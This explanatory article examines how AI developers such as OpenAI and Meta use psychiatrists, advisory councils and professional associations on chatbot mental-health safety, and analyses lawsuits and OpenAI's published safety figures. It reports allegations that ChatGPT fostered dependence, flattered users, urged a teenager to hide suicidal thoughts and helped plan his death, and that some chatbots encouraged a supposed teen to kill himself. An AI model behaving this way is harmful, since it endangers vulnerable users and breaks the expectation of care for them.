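# Clinicians inside AI companies: mental-health safety, conflicts of interest and independence

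## Why AI developers began to recruit mental-health clinicians

AI developers such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta train the models behind chatbots and offer them to the public. Some now employ psychiatrists and psychologists, pay other clinicians to review chatbot answers, or appoint councils of outside experts on wellbeing. The clinicians, who are trained to assess and treat patients, are mostly psychiatrists, clinical psychologists and crisis workers. They help the company decide how the chatbot should answer someone who is suicidal, losing touch with reality, or coming to depend on it, but they do not treat users themselves.

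### A general tool that people use in distress

A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude takes almost any request in ordinary language. Other companies sell companion chatbots, such as Replika, specifically for friendship, romance or emotional support. People also bring their troubles to general-purpose chatbots, even though, as NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) points out, developers do not market them as health care and governments do not regulate them as health care. The same underlying technology produces the answers in both kinds of chatbot, and JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, concluded that the distinction between them is not meaningful for policy purposes.

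Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional support depend heavily on how the question is asked. A 2026 Pew survey cited by JCOTS found that 14% of American adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support, while the UK's AI Security Institute found that about a third of its respondents had used them for emotional support within a year. Even the higher figure may miss some people. At a January 2026 panel summarised in the National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health*, Laura Erickson-Schroth, chief medical officer of the Jed Foundation, a mental-health charity, said that many young people ask chatbots about things that weigh on their mental health without thinking of these as mental-health questions.

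Some of this use happens in a crisis. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old former health policy analyst, confided for months in a ChatGPT "therapist" named Harry. Her human therapist, her parents and her closest friend did not know that she was suicidal. She died by suicide in February 2025, and her family learned of the nearly 1,800 pages of conversations only months later. Her parents told NPR that they had decided against suing.

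In October 2025, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's active users in a given week showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) or mania (a state of abnormally high mood and energy). About 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. Three weeks earlier, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week (Willison, *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, 2025). With that many users, the percentages represent roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people a week.

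OpenAI explains that these numbers are rough because the conversations are so rare that a small error in detection changes the total a lot. If 7 users in 10,000 are in a psychotic or manic emergency, a detector might find all seven but wrongly flag one in every thousand of the others. It would then flag about 17 people, more than double the true number, with ten of them flagged by mistake. The estimate can also be too low, since a person who only hints at suicide will not appear in a count of explicit indicators. Nor are the figures evidence that ChatGPT made anyone worse, because any population of 800 million includes many people in crisis, whatever software they use.

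The audience has grown since. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that it had passed one billion active users, CTV News reported, and by late September it was claiming 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). At the old rates, that would be about 840,000 and 1.8 million people. But the rates may well have changed, since OpenAI warned in 2025 that they could shift materially as its methods and users changed.

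### Lawsuits, inquiries and new laws

OpenAI called in clinicians before any family had sued it over a suicide. In early August 2025, the company announced that it had worked with more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries and was convening an advisory group on mental health and youth development. Digital Health's *ChatGPT announces changes to address mental health concerns* (2025) linked the announcement to concerns already reported in the press that people were using chatbots as a free substitute for therapy. Another developer had already faced a lawsuit over a suicide: in October 2024, a mother sued Character.AI, which runs a companion chatbot, over the death of her teenage son.

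The lawsuits raised the stakes. On 26 August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Altman in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam that April. They allege that ChatGPT, then running GPT-4o, cultivated a psychological dependence in him, urged him to keep his suicidal thoughts from his family and helped him plan his death. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) describes a part of the complaint that is closely relevant to what clinicians might do. According to the parents, OpenAI's automated systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 23 of them with over 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than twenty a week by April, and the chatbot kept engaging with him throughout. If that account is right, the software detected the danger but the company had no adequate rule for responding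 to it. The parents also allege that OpenAI tested its models' safety almost entirely on isolated prompts, although it had designed the product for long conversations.

OpenAI responded the same day with *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which said that recent cases of people using ChatGPT in acute crises "weigh heavily on us". A week later, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* set out a 120-day plan that promised parental controls and described the work as "guided by expert input". In October, the company released a model update that more than 170 clinicians had worked on.

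Fortune (2025) reported seven more lawsuits against OpenAI in California in November 2025, filed on behalf of six adults and one teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that the company released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was manipulative and dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. In February 2026 a California court joined twelve cases into one coordinated proceeding, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December the proceeding had grown to 33 cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The two sides still dispute whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI says it is a service, which would exempt it from strict liability for defective products.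 The company has also asked the public to reserve judgement because, it says, first filings often leave out much of what happened.

Governments acted after families did. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor companion-style chatbots for harm to children. Florida became the first US state to sue OpenAI in June 2026, and British Columbia sued in September. On 14 October eight more states filed coordinated suits. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The attorneys general accuse the company of keeping up a façade of safety that included an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research and the age rating OpenAI chose for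 its app.

Some states had also barred apps from offering therapeutic decision-making by January 2026, according to Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care*. During 2026, lawmakers in more than 30 states introduced close to 100 chatbot bills, and 16 states had passed one by the end of July, according to the Virginia commission JCOTS. Most of these laws address emotional dependence, self-harm and delusional thinking. JCOTS acknowledged that there is still little population-level evidence that particular design features cause harm. It recommended legislation anyway, arguing that some individual harms were extreme and that voluntary promises by social media companies had mostly failed to prevent harm on their platforms.

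### What engineers lack and what companies gain

A developer under this kind of pressure has a technical problem as well as a legal one. A chatbot learns how to answer partly from examples and scores, so somebody has to decide which answers to a frightened or suicidal person should score well, and engineers have no particular training for that.

AI developers need clinicians partly to help recognise risk that users do not state. A filter can catch a plain statement of intent, but hints are harder to detect, especially when they build up over weeks. One of the October 2026 lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April. His family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) allege that ChatGPT drew him, unprompted, into philosophical conversations that convinced him that life was suffering and death was freedom. No court has yet tested this claim. If it is true, many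 of the early messages would have looked like a bright teenager's interest in philosophy, and noticing the change would have taken someone who knew the warning signs.

Clinicians also know that a kind answer can do damage. Vaile Wright, a psychologist at the American Psychological Association (APA), told the National Academy of Medicine panel that chatbots unconditionally validate what a person is already doing, "which feels very good" but "is not therapy". A therapist helps the patient examine a harmful thought and find another way of seeing things, whereas a chatbot that merely agrees may strengthen the thought. OpenAI has published a sample exchange in which a user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts and inserting new ones. Agreeing would sound sympathetic but would feed the delusion. In OpenAI's model answer, the chatbot acknowledges the fear, states plainly that no aircraft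 can do this, offers a breathing exercise and asks whether the user could talk to a professional or a friend.

Even the standard safe reply, giving a crisis line number, has limits. ChatGPT gave Sophie Rottenberg the US suicide and crisis line number, and nobody knows whether she used it. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide-prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a person who intends to die needs to be connected to a human who can assess the risk and get them into care. It is a clinical question when in a conversation a chatbot should push for that, and how hard.

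Clinicians do not all agree on questions like these. When OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists mark answers as desirable or undesirable, pairs of them agreed between 71% and 77% of the time. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so this agreement is weaker than it may look. Clinicians give a developer informed judgement, but that judgement varies a good deal, so it matters which clinicians the developer picks and what it does when they disagree.

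The company gains something else by having them, which is reassurance for other people. OpenAI's October 2025 post mentions the 170 experts in its opening sentence, ahead of any result. In February 2026 the company put news of the coordinated lawsuits and an account of its work with clinicians on the same page, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). When the eight states sued, its reply included a promise to "continue to work with experts", as Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reported. There is a courtroom use as well. A claim of negligence turns on whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a record of consulting psychiatrists is helpful evidence that it did. (A record of overruling them would be very unhelpful, and the November 2025 plaintiffs lean on just that sort of allegation about internal warnings.)

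The clinical work can still be genuine, since a company can want a safer chatbot and a better defence, and the same psychiatrist can supply both. But an announcement of expert involvement is weak evidence of safety, because a developer has reason to make it whether or not its chatbot is safer. Psychiatrists noticed this early. On the day the Raines filed their suit, Psychiatric Times (2025) published a commentary on whether readers should trust OpenAI's new promises to make ChatGPT safe for psychiatric patients or judge the company by its earlier conduct.

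### Credibility and influence

That commentary is about belief, which is a separate matter from whether the chatbot gets any better. *Credibility* is the degree to which an outsider has good reason to believe what a clinician says about a product. A famous professor may persuade everybody without giving them any such reason. *Influence* is the degree to which a product or a decision differs because of what a clinician said. Judging it means asking what the company would have done if the clinician had said nothing.

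Clinicians' advice can influence an AI company while having little credibility with outsiders. The clinicians who worked on OpenAI's October 2025 update wrote ideal answers, rated the safety of real ones and compared the new model with its predecessors. OpenAI says they found 39% to 52% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. This may be accurate, and their work may have changed how the model treats people in distress, but outsiders have only the company's word for it. OpenAI recruited the clinicians, chose the conversations, defined an undesired answer and wrote the summary. It keeps the resulting evaluations for internal use, so outsiders can't check whether the clinicians judged well.

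By contrast, members of the National Academy of Medicine panel spoke publicly, under their own names, at an event that no AI developer ran, and they gave reasons that other clinicians could dispute. They urged developers to limit how long a user can talk to a chatbot, or to wipe its memory daily, so that harmful ideas would not build up over long conversations. Developers were not required to do either. ChatGPT already had a gentle reminder to take a break, aimed at the same danger, but a user experiencing delusions could ignore it.

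A clinician or a professional body can also move from one position towards the other. In August 2026, seven months after Wright spoke on that panel, OpenAI announced that it was working with her association, the APA, in *Working with the American Psychological Association on youth mental health and AI* (2026). OpenAI may be more willing to listen to the APA than it was in January. Readers of the APA's next statement about chatbots will also want to know the terms of the arrangement.

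## The roles clinicians hold at AI developers

An AI developer that says it is working with mental-health experts may employ a psychiatrist, have sent chatbot answers to hundreds of clinicians to grade, or have hosted some professors at its office for a day. To judge the claim, a reader needs to know who chooses and pays the clinicians, what data they see, what they may publish and whether they can block anything.

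How clinicians are selected and paid, and how freely they can publish, mainly affect their credibility. Access to data mainly affects their influence, because a clinician who never sees how people talk to the chatbot can give only general advice. Influence also depends on whether the clinician has a *power to hold*, a formal right to stop or delay a release until someone has answered a safety objection. Without it, the clinician has to persuade people who may be busy or have other priorities.

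The table compares six roles. "Not public" means that the developer announced the arrangement without giving the terms.

| Role | Example | Who chooses and pays | What data they see | What they may publish | Can they block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Declan Grabb and Sara Johansen at OpenAI | The developer does both | Internal data, but how much is not public | Not public | Not public |
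| Contracted reviewer | OpenAI's Global Physician Network | The developer chooses; pay is not public | Conversations and answers that the developer selects | Not public | Not public |
| Council member | The wellbeing councils at OpenAI and Meta | The developer chooses; pay is not public | Briefings from staff; anything more is not public | Not public | No, they advise |
| Partner professional association | The American Psychological Association, with OpenAI | Both sides agree to the work; money is not public | Not public | Its own guidance; any limits in the agreement are not public | Not public |
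| Grant holder | A university researcher with developer funding | The developer picks the project and pays for it | Depends on the grant | Usually the results, subject to the grant's terms | No |
| Outside evaluator | A psychiatrist or laboratory that tests chatbots | The evaluator chooses itself; funding varies | The public product, unless the developer allows more | Whatever it finds, unless it accepted limits in return for access | No |

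### Employees and reviewers

In 2025 OpenAI told the news site Futurism that it had hired a full-time psychiatrist with a background in forensic psychiatry, which deals with legal questions such as a defendant's state of mind. The psychiatrist was to help research how the company's products affect users' mental health. Landymore wrote in *OpenAI Says It's Hired a Forensic Psychiatrist* that it was unclear how large the role would be or whether anyone would heed the advice. Landymore doesn't name the psychiatrist, but the description fits Declan Grabb. *Virtual Event*, an OpenAI webinar listing, describes Grabb as a researcher on the company's Safety Systems team with a background in forensic psychiatry.

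Before joining OpenAI, Grabb had tested its models as a member of the OpenAI Forum, a community the company runs for outsiders. He had also written about the risks of using language models for automated mental health care. At the webinar he chaired a panel of psychiatrists and psychologists from universities and hospitals, so his job evidently includes dealing with clinicians outside the company as well as research.

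In August 2026 OpenAI identified Sara Johansen, also a psychiatrist, as its head of mental health and well-being product policy. People in product policy help decide what a product should do, whereas safety researchers typically measure a model's behavior. The titles suggest that Johansen is closer to decisions about features, although OpenAI has not said whether either of them can hold a release.

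Employees can have good access and still have little influence. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, a New York Times investigation by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, gives an example, though the staff in it were safety researchers rather than clinicians as such. In autumn 2024, researchers at OpenAI and MIT analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who agreed to use the chatbot daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. One idea from the study was to nudge people in very long sessions to take a break. But the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team, and some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorously designed. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

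The sceptical colleagues had a point that the link between heavy chatbot use and poor outcomes does not show that the use caused them, since people who are already lonely or unwell may use a chatbot more. But a reminder to take a break is a small change and easy to withdraw, so weak evidence may be enough to justify it. Nobody at OpenAI had to settle that argument, because the researchers could only suggest the reminder. A right to publish would not have helped them either, since the findings went online in March 2025 and the reminder still had to wait. With a power to hold, the researchers could have made the product team give an answer.

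OpenAI's contracted reviewers are far more numerous than its staff clinicians. The company calls its pool of reviewers the Global Physician Network, although it includes psychologists as well as physicians. In September 2025 it was recruiting specialists in eating disorders and adolescent health, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI’s mental health roadmap*. By late October the network had nearly 300 members who had practised in 60 countries, including the more than 170 who had helped with that month's model update. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says more than a million people a week show severe mental* (2025) calls these 170 "mental health experts", but in the statement it quotes, OpenAI describes them as psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners. (Family doctors do treat a lot of depression, so their views are useful. They are not specialists in psychosis, though.)

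By August 2026 OpenAI said it worked with more than 260 mental health experts. This figure may not be comparable with the earlier 170, which counted members of the network who had helped over a few months. OpenAI did not say whether the 260 all belonged to the network or over what period they had worked. Neither figure shows how much work each expert did, since a psychiatrist who marked ten answers in an evening would count the same as one who spent the whole summer on the project.

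Crisis services, family expectations and the way people talk about suicide differ between countries, and a large pool of clinicians can catch differences that a few psychiatrists in San Francisco would mostly miss. A large pool also makes it possible to measure how much clinicians disagree. Each reviewer, though, sees only a small part of the process. She can judge whether an answer was safe, but not whether OpenAI trained the model on her verdict, gave it much weight, or picked a fair sample of conversations.

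### Advisory councils

Council members discuss what the company should aim for and do not usually grade individual answers. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) describes their role as advising, posing questions and helping to define healthy interactions with AI for people of all ages. Their role covers ChatGPT and Sora, the company's video generator. At the council's first meeting, held in person in October 2025, members heard about OpenAI's current work and met the teams they would advise. OpenAI promised regular check-ins and recurring meetings on topics such as how a chatbot should behave in complex or sensitive situations.

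OpenAI is open in the announcement about making the decisions itself: "We remain responsible for the decisions we make". One advantage of this advisory arrangement is that OpenAI, which built the product and can change it, can't easily blame a harmful decision on its advisers. However, the council can object to a plan without being able to stop it. In early 2026 its members unanimously opposed erotic chat in ChatGPT, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI's own mental health experts unanimously opposed "naughty" ChatGPT launch*, but OpenAI went ahead with the plan.

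Becker's Behavioral Health's *OpenAI forms AI, well-being council* counted eight members at the launch. Not all were clinicians. They were:

- David Bickham of Boston Children's Hospital, who studies how social media affects young people;
- Mathilde Cerioli of the nonprofit everyone.AI, who has a doctorate in cognitive neuroscience and studies children's development;
- Munmun De Choudhury of Georgia Tech, a professor of computing who works on mental health online;
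- Tracy Dennis-Tiwary of Hunter College, a psychology professor who also co-founded a company that makes digital games for mental health;
- Sara Johansen, the psychiatrist who founded Stanford's Digital Mental Health Clinic;
- David Mohr of Northwestern University, who studies how technology can prevent and treat depression and anxiety;
- Andrew Przybylski of Oxford, who studies human behaviour and technology;
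- Robert Ross, a former paediatrician and foundation president who had already advised a commission on OpenAI's nonprofit arm.

On the day OpenAI announced the council, Belanger (2025) pointed out in *OpenAI unveils “wellness” council; suicide prevention expert not included* that none of its eight members specialized in suicide prevention. The Raine lawsuit had been filed seven weeks before the announcement. A month before it, dozens of suicide-prevention experts had urged OpenAI to consult people who knew the research on what works.

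Two points count in the company's favour, though I don't think they fully answer the criticism. OpenAI says its physician network includes clinicians who work in crisis intervention, so the company may have had expertise that the council lacked. De Choudhury had also done relevant research. A 2023 study of hers, funded in part by the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, found that chatbots offering therapy detected suicidal behaviour only about half the time.

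The network's reviewers answer questions from OpenAI, while the council discusses which questions matter. A suicide-prevention specialist would be most useful in the council's discussions.

The members held different views of chatbots. De Choudhury had told The New York Times that a bond with a machine "can be better than not having any connection at all", and Przybylski had co-written a study disputing the idea that internet access has harmed mental health in general. But Mohr had told The Wall Street Journal that chatbots were not close to acting as therapists, and Dennis-Tiwary had written that using such unreliable technology with children was "of immense ethical concern". OpenAI evidently did not pick only enthusiasts, but it did pick every member, and it sets the agenda. Belanger noticed that some of the earliest discussions were about what well-being is and how ChatGPT might improve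 people's lives, rather than how it might harm them.

The clearest sign of the advisers' influence comes from before the council formally existed. OpenAI says it consulted individual members about which parental controls to build first and how to tell parents that a teenager might be in distress, and that their feedback shaped the tone of the messages. Tone matters because a frightened parent may act on an alert within minutes, but when to send an alert matters more. OpenAI has confirmed that it will not always notify parents when a teenager expresses an intent to self-harm, and it has not said what the advisers thought of that limit. In February 2026, OpenAI said the council and the physician network were also working with it on a "trusted contact" feature, which would let an adult name someone for ChatGPT to notify.

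Meta set up its AI Wellbeing Expert Council in April 2026 to advise on a narrower subject, AI products for teenagers. According to Meta's *Helping Parents Understand the Conversations Their Teens Are Having With AI*, the council draws on three older advisory groups, which deal with suicide and self-harm, young people, and body image. New members bring expertise in responsible and ethical AI. Meta's staff are to meet the council regularly to describe what they are building and collect feedback for the policy and product teams. Meta says the council has already given "valuable input" on a tool that shows parents which topics a teenager has raised with Meta's AI assistant over the past week, but does not say what that input was.

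Meta's council includes someone from the National Council for Suicide Prevention, who brings the kind of expertise that critics found missing at OpenAI. But the announcement lists members' institutions and not their names. An outsider can look up what Mohr or Dennis-Tiwary has written about chatbots and ask them what they think now, but can't do the same for a member identified only by an institution, such as the University of Michigan.

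Meta has been more specific about its older group of suicide and self-harm advisers, who come from more than 20 countries. Meta's *Working with experts around the world to support our global community* attributes several changes in its social media rules to consultations with them. The company stopped showing graphic images of cutting, even when the person posting was asking for support. It also banned fictional suicide content such as memes and put a warning screen over pictures of healed cuts. Outsiders can check that such rules exist and debate whether they are wise, which they cannot do with a description like "valuable input". Only Meta can say whether it would have made the changes without the advisers.

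### Professional associations and other partners

Unlike an individual adviser, a professional association speaks for a field and can continue to do so after its arrangement with a developer ends. The APA was a prominent critic of chatbots before it became OpenAI's partner. In February 2025 its chief executive, Arthur Evans, warned a Federal Trade Commission panel about chatbots that pose as therapists but merely reinforce a user's thinking. Evans cited court cases about two teenagers who had consulted "psychologists" on Character.AI, according to The New York Times' *Human therapists prepare for battle against AI pretenders* (2025).

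Eighteen months later, in OpenAI's announcement of its joint work with the American Psychological Association (APA) on young people, Evans said that the APA knows what responsible design looks like and that the work would get that knowledge to "the people building these systems". This is consistent with his earlier warning, since someone who objects to how chatbots are designed has good reason to talk to the designers. The APA makes the same case for its technology arm, APA Labs, saying that the association wants "a voice at the table" with investors and technology companies so that it can influence what they make.

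The plans are mostly about people outside OpenAI. The two organisations intend to write guides that help parents support healthy use and recognise when an adult should step in. They also plan materials to help clinicians and school psychologists spot and respond to over-reliance on AI, and meetings with teenagers, families and schools. All of this could be useful even if ChatGPT never changed. The connection to the chatbot's own behaviour is much less direct. OpenAI says that over time the work "can help inform stronger safeguards", but not which safeguards, who would decide on them, or what the APA could do if it disagreed. The announcement also leaves out whether either organisation is paying the other and whether the APA needs OpenAI's agreement before it publishes what it learns.

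In December 2026, a banner above the *Editorial Fellow* page on the American Psychological Association's website named Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as founding supporters of the APA's new Center for Behavioral Science and AI. The banner gives no amounts. Having four supporters should make the centre less dependent on any one of them. It could probably publish a finding that Google disliked, for example, if the other three continued their support, but it would be harder to publish one that all four disliked.

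The American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) came out nine months before OpenAI announced its work with the association, so readers can compare the APA's future statements with it. It attributes people's use of chatbots for emotional support partly to loneliness, a shortage of therapists and an insurance system that leaves many patients without options. If a later advisory is less critical of the same products, readers can ask whether new evidence justifies the change.

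Anthropic's partners include ThroughLine, which maintains a directory of crisis helplines, and the International Association for Suicide Prevention, whose members include researchers and clinicians. Anyone can check whether the helpline numbers work, but the association's advice on how a chatbot should talk about suicide is harder to judge from outside, because it may not change the chatbot's answers.

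### Grant holders and outside evaluators

A grant holder works at a university or a charity and does research that a developer pays for. Nick Obradovich, a scientist at the Laureate Institute for Brain Research who spoke on Grabb's panel, did postdoctoral work at Harvard with support from two US government agencies and OpenAI. Anthropic also gives research grants. The developer influences the research mainly at the start, by choosing which questions to fund. After that, the researcher usually runs the study and writes it up, and the developer does not have to act on the findings. The terms of the grant may still limit what data the researcher sees or when she can publish.

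An outside evaluator tests a developer's models and publishes the results under its own name, as the nonprofit Transluce does. Sometimes an evaluator needs only a user account. Landymore describes a psychiatrist who posed as a teenager on several popular chatbots. Some encouraged him to kill himself when he spoke of wanting to reach the "afterlife", or to "get rid" of his parents when he complained about them. No company had chosen him, and none could stop him from reporting what he found. But a few staged conversations can show only that a dangerous answer is possible, not how often real teenagers receive one, which only the developer has the data to work out.

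An evaluator generally has to cooperate with the company to get such data, so the roles of evaluator and collaborator begin to overlap. The MIT laboratory that had studied heavy users with OpenAI later tested a newer ChatGPT model in simulated mental-health crises. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it found that the model had significantly improved but still responded poorly to people who felt addicted to chatbots. The earlier collaboration is a reason to look carefully at the reported improvement, but the criticism offers some reassurance because it concerns dependence on the product itself, which a developer might well prefer not to discuss.

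### From council member to employee

Clinicians also move between roles. Stanford HAI's undated profile, *Sara Johansen*, describes Johansen as a resident psychiatrist who advised start-ups and consulted for industry on the design of mental-health products. In October 2025 she joined OpenAI's council as an outside expert. By August 2026 she was on the company's staff, leading its policy on the subject she had advised it on. OpenAI's announcement of the APA work gives her new title but does not mention her time on the council.

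The council's page changed too. In June 2026 it listed six members, without Johansen or Przybylski, under the original date of 14 October 2025, with no note that anyone had left, or why. A reader who had not seen the news reports from the previous autumn would have taken the six for the original council.

None of this is evidence about Johansen's motives, and the move may well be good for users. A psychiatrist on the staff can see a feature while it is still a draft, look at data that a council member might never see, and raise an objection the same day instead of at the next meeting. Johansen also knows what the council has asked for and can press for it from inside. But she is no longer an outside voice. OpenAI pays her salary, and she speaks publicly on its behalf, so outsiders have less reason to treat her praise of its safeguards as independent. The council also lost some expertise,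 because Johansen was the only psychiatrist among the original eight members and the list of six has none.

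## How clinical judgement enters a model and what it has changed

A psychiatrist's opinion can change a chatbot only after the developer has turned it into something a model can be trained on or tested against. OpenAI has published an outline of how it does this. Clinicians contribute at most steps, but the company also makes a decision at each step, and its decision is often the larger one.

### From a clinician's opinion to a trained model

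The process starts with a list of harms. For its October 2025 update, OpenAI worked on psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. It chose psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and it considered the most acute depression already covered by its suicide work. The clinicians it consulted then "validated" these choices. Confirming a list is a smaller job than drawing one up, because a psychiatrist can readily agree that psychosis matters without being asked what is missing. The October results did not cover eating disorders, for example, although OpenAI was recruiting specialists in them that autumn.

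For each harm, the company then writes a *taxonomy*, a guide that sorts sensitive conversations into types and describes the desired and undesired answers for each. The one for emotional reliance separates healthy use from signs that someone is exclusively attached to the chatbot at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. Under that wording, a widower who talks to ChatGPT for four hours every evening but still sees his daughter on Sundays might well count as a healthy user. Outside experts review the definitions and can object to them, but OpenAI decides whether to change them.

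Clinicians influence a model most directly when they write ideal replies and rate real ones. A developer can train the model to imitate the clinicians' replies, or use their ratings to build and check an automated *grader*, a second model that scores answers against written criteria. A grader can score far more answers than any group of psychiatrists, so the developer can have the chatbot attempt many replies and adjust it towards the ones that score well. OpenAI did not explain how it divided the clinicians' work between training and testing. That division affects how much influence they had, because a reply used in training may shape millions of later conversations, while a rating in a final comparison only evaluates a model that already exists.

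Before release, the developer tests the model on hard cases. Clinicians helped OpenAI write these tests, and since GPT-5.1, in late 2025, OpenAI has included mental health and emotional reliance in the baseline safety checks it runs on new models. The company chooses the conversations and the test conditions, and decides whether a poor score should delay the launch. Newer models can do more or less reasoning before they reply, and in August 2026 OpenAI said that it runs its mental-health tests at the lowest reasoning setting because that is how most people use the product. This is a sensible choice, since few people in distress use the highest setting. The same release included OpenAI's first separate tests for users under 18.

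After release, the company uses software to look for signs of risk in real conversations. Clinicians can advise on what counts as a sign, but the company has the data.

In 2026 clinicians also helped OpenAI decide how ChatGPT should use earlier signs of danger. A request can look harmless unless the chatbot knows what the same person wrote the week before, so OpenAI introduced safety summaries, which are short factual notes about those signs. A specially trained model writes the notes, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI credits psychiatrists and psychologists with helping to decide when to create a note, how much earlier context to consider and for how long. These are clinical questions because a suicidal crisis can pass within days, and a chatbot that remembers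 it for too long might keep treating someone who has recovered as if they were still at risk. But OpenAI says only that it keeps the notes "for a limited time", so outsiders can't tell how long the clinicians recommended or whether the company agreed.

### The October 2025 results

OpenAI measured the October update in three ways. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 answers, comparing the new GPT-5 with older models. Automated graders scored the new model and its August predecessor on more than 1,000 challenging conversations in each area. The company also estimated how often answers in real users' conversations still fell short of its taxonomies.

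| Area | Fall in undesired answers, as judged by clinicians (compared with GPT-4o) | Compliance on hard test set (August GPT-5 → October GPT-5) | Fall in failures on hard test set | Estimated fall in failures in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 39% (677 answers) | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (630 answers) | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% |
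| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 answers) | 50% → 97% | 94% | about 80% |

OpenAI published every figure here except the falls in failures on the hard test set, which are calculated from the compliance scores. On self-harm and suicide, compliance rose from 77% to 91%, so failures fell from 23% to 9%, a drop of 14 percentage points, or about 61%. A company could honestly report either that compliance rose 14 points or that failures fell 61%. The second sounds far more impressive, and it is arguably the better measure too, since failures are what may hurt someone.

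OpenAI reported only relative reductions for the clinicians' review and the live traffic, so its figures don't show how often undesired answers still occur. A 39% reduction could mean that they fell from 50% of answers to about 30%, or from 10% to about 6%, and a model at 6% would be much safer than one at 30%.

The three measurements are not interchangeable. OpenAI selected the test conversations because they were likely to draw out bad answers, and describes its tests in the GPT-5.1 system card as closer to a "worst case". They are typically very long conversations in which an older model has already responded badly and the new model has to recover. A failure rate of 8% on such a test does not measure how often ChatGPT fails ordinary users. Live-traffic figures do cover ordinary users, but only in conversations that the detection software recognises. The clinicians' review adds professional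 judgement, but it used a small sample and a different comparison model.

The clinicians and the software were probably counting different things in different conversations, so their figures are hard to combine. On psychosis and mania, the clinicians found 39% fewer undesired answers from the new model than from GPT-4o, so it had 61% of GPT-4o's failures. In live traffic, it had 35% of the August GPT-5's failures. If both results were on the same scale, the August GPT-5 would have failed about 1.7 times as often as GPT-4o (61 divided by 35), which is less likely.

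News coverage has confused these figures. A German report, heise online's *ChatGPT*, misread the 65–80% fall as meaning that more than 20% of answers still fell short of OpenAI's standard. The fall means that 20% to 35% of the earlier *failures* remained, which could be a tiny share of all answers. The report also applied the 27% and 92% scores to users' own conversations, although those scores came from the hard test set. It correctly noted that OpenAI had used GPT-4o for one comparison and an earlier GPT-5 for another, and found the reason unclear.

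Reliability scores can differ even between two hard tests. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that its latest models were over 95% reliable in a set of challenging long conversations. In May 2026, it reported that new safeguards had improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations involving suicide and self-harm. If this means that the share of safe answers grew by half, that share was at most two-thirds before the change, since it can't exceed 100% afterwards, and ChatGPT had been failing at least a third of the newer test. The earlier figure could still be correct, but the difference shows how much a reliability score depends on who picked the conversations and how hard they tried to find bad ones.

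### What the hard test sets measured

The largest gain in the table, from 27% to 92%, partly reflects how the test was built. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built its new mental-health and emotional-reliance tests around cases that its existing models were handling poorly, so the August model was bound to score badly. OpenAI also tested that model retrospectively, because the test did not exist when the model was released. The October model did learn to handle those cases, but it may have weaknesses of its own that a test built from its predecessor's mistakes is not designed to find.

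In the announcement, OpenAI presents the 92% and 97% as compliance with its desired behaviour, but the matching scores in the addendum, 0.926 and 0.976, come from a measure called "not_unsafe", which checks only that an answer contains nothing OpenAI's policies disallow. A chatbot that responds to a manic user by changing the subject might pass this test without helping the user.

Other scores in the addendum allow a rough judgement of how much the mental-health work achieved, because the October model also improved on content where clinicians had no obvious role. Failures fell by 58% on sexual and exploitative content and 29% on non-violent illegal activity, but only 5% on hateful threats. On the addendum's two self-harm tests (which gave different scores from the 77% and 91% above), failures fell by 47% and 44%, no more than a general improvement in the model might have produced. They fell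 much further on mental health (about 90%) and emotional reliance (about 95%). Evidently OpenAI made a targeted effort on delusions and dependence, and it worked by the company's own measure.

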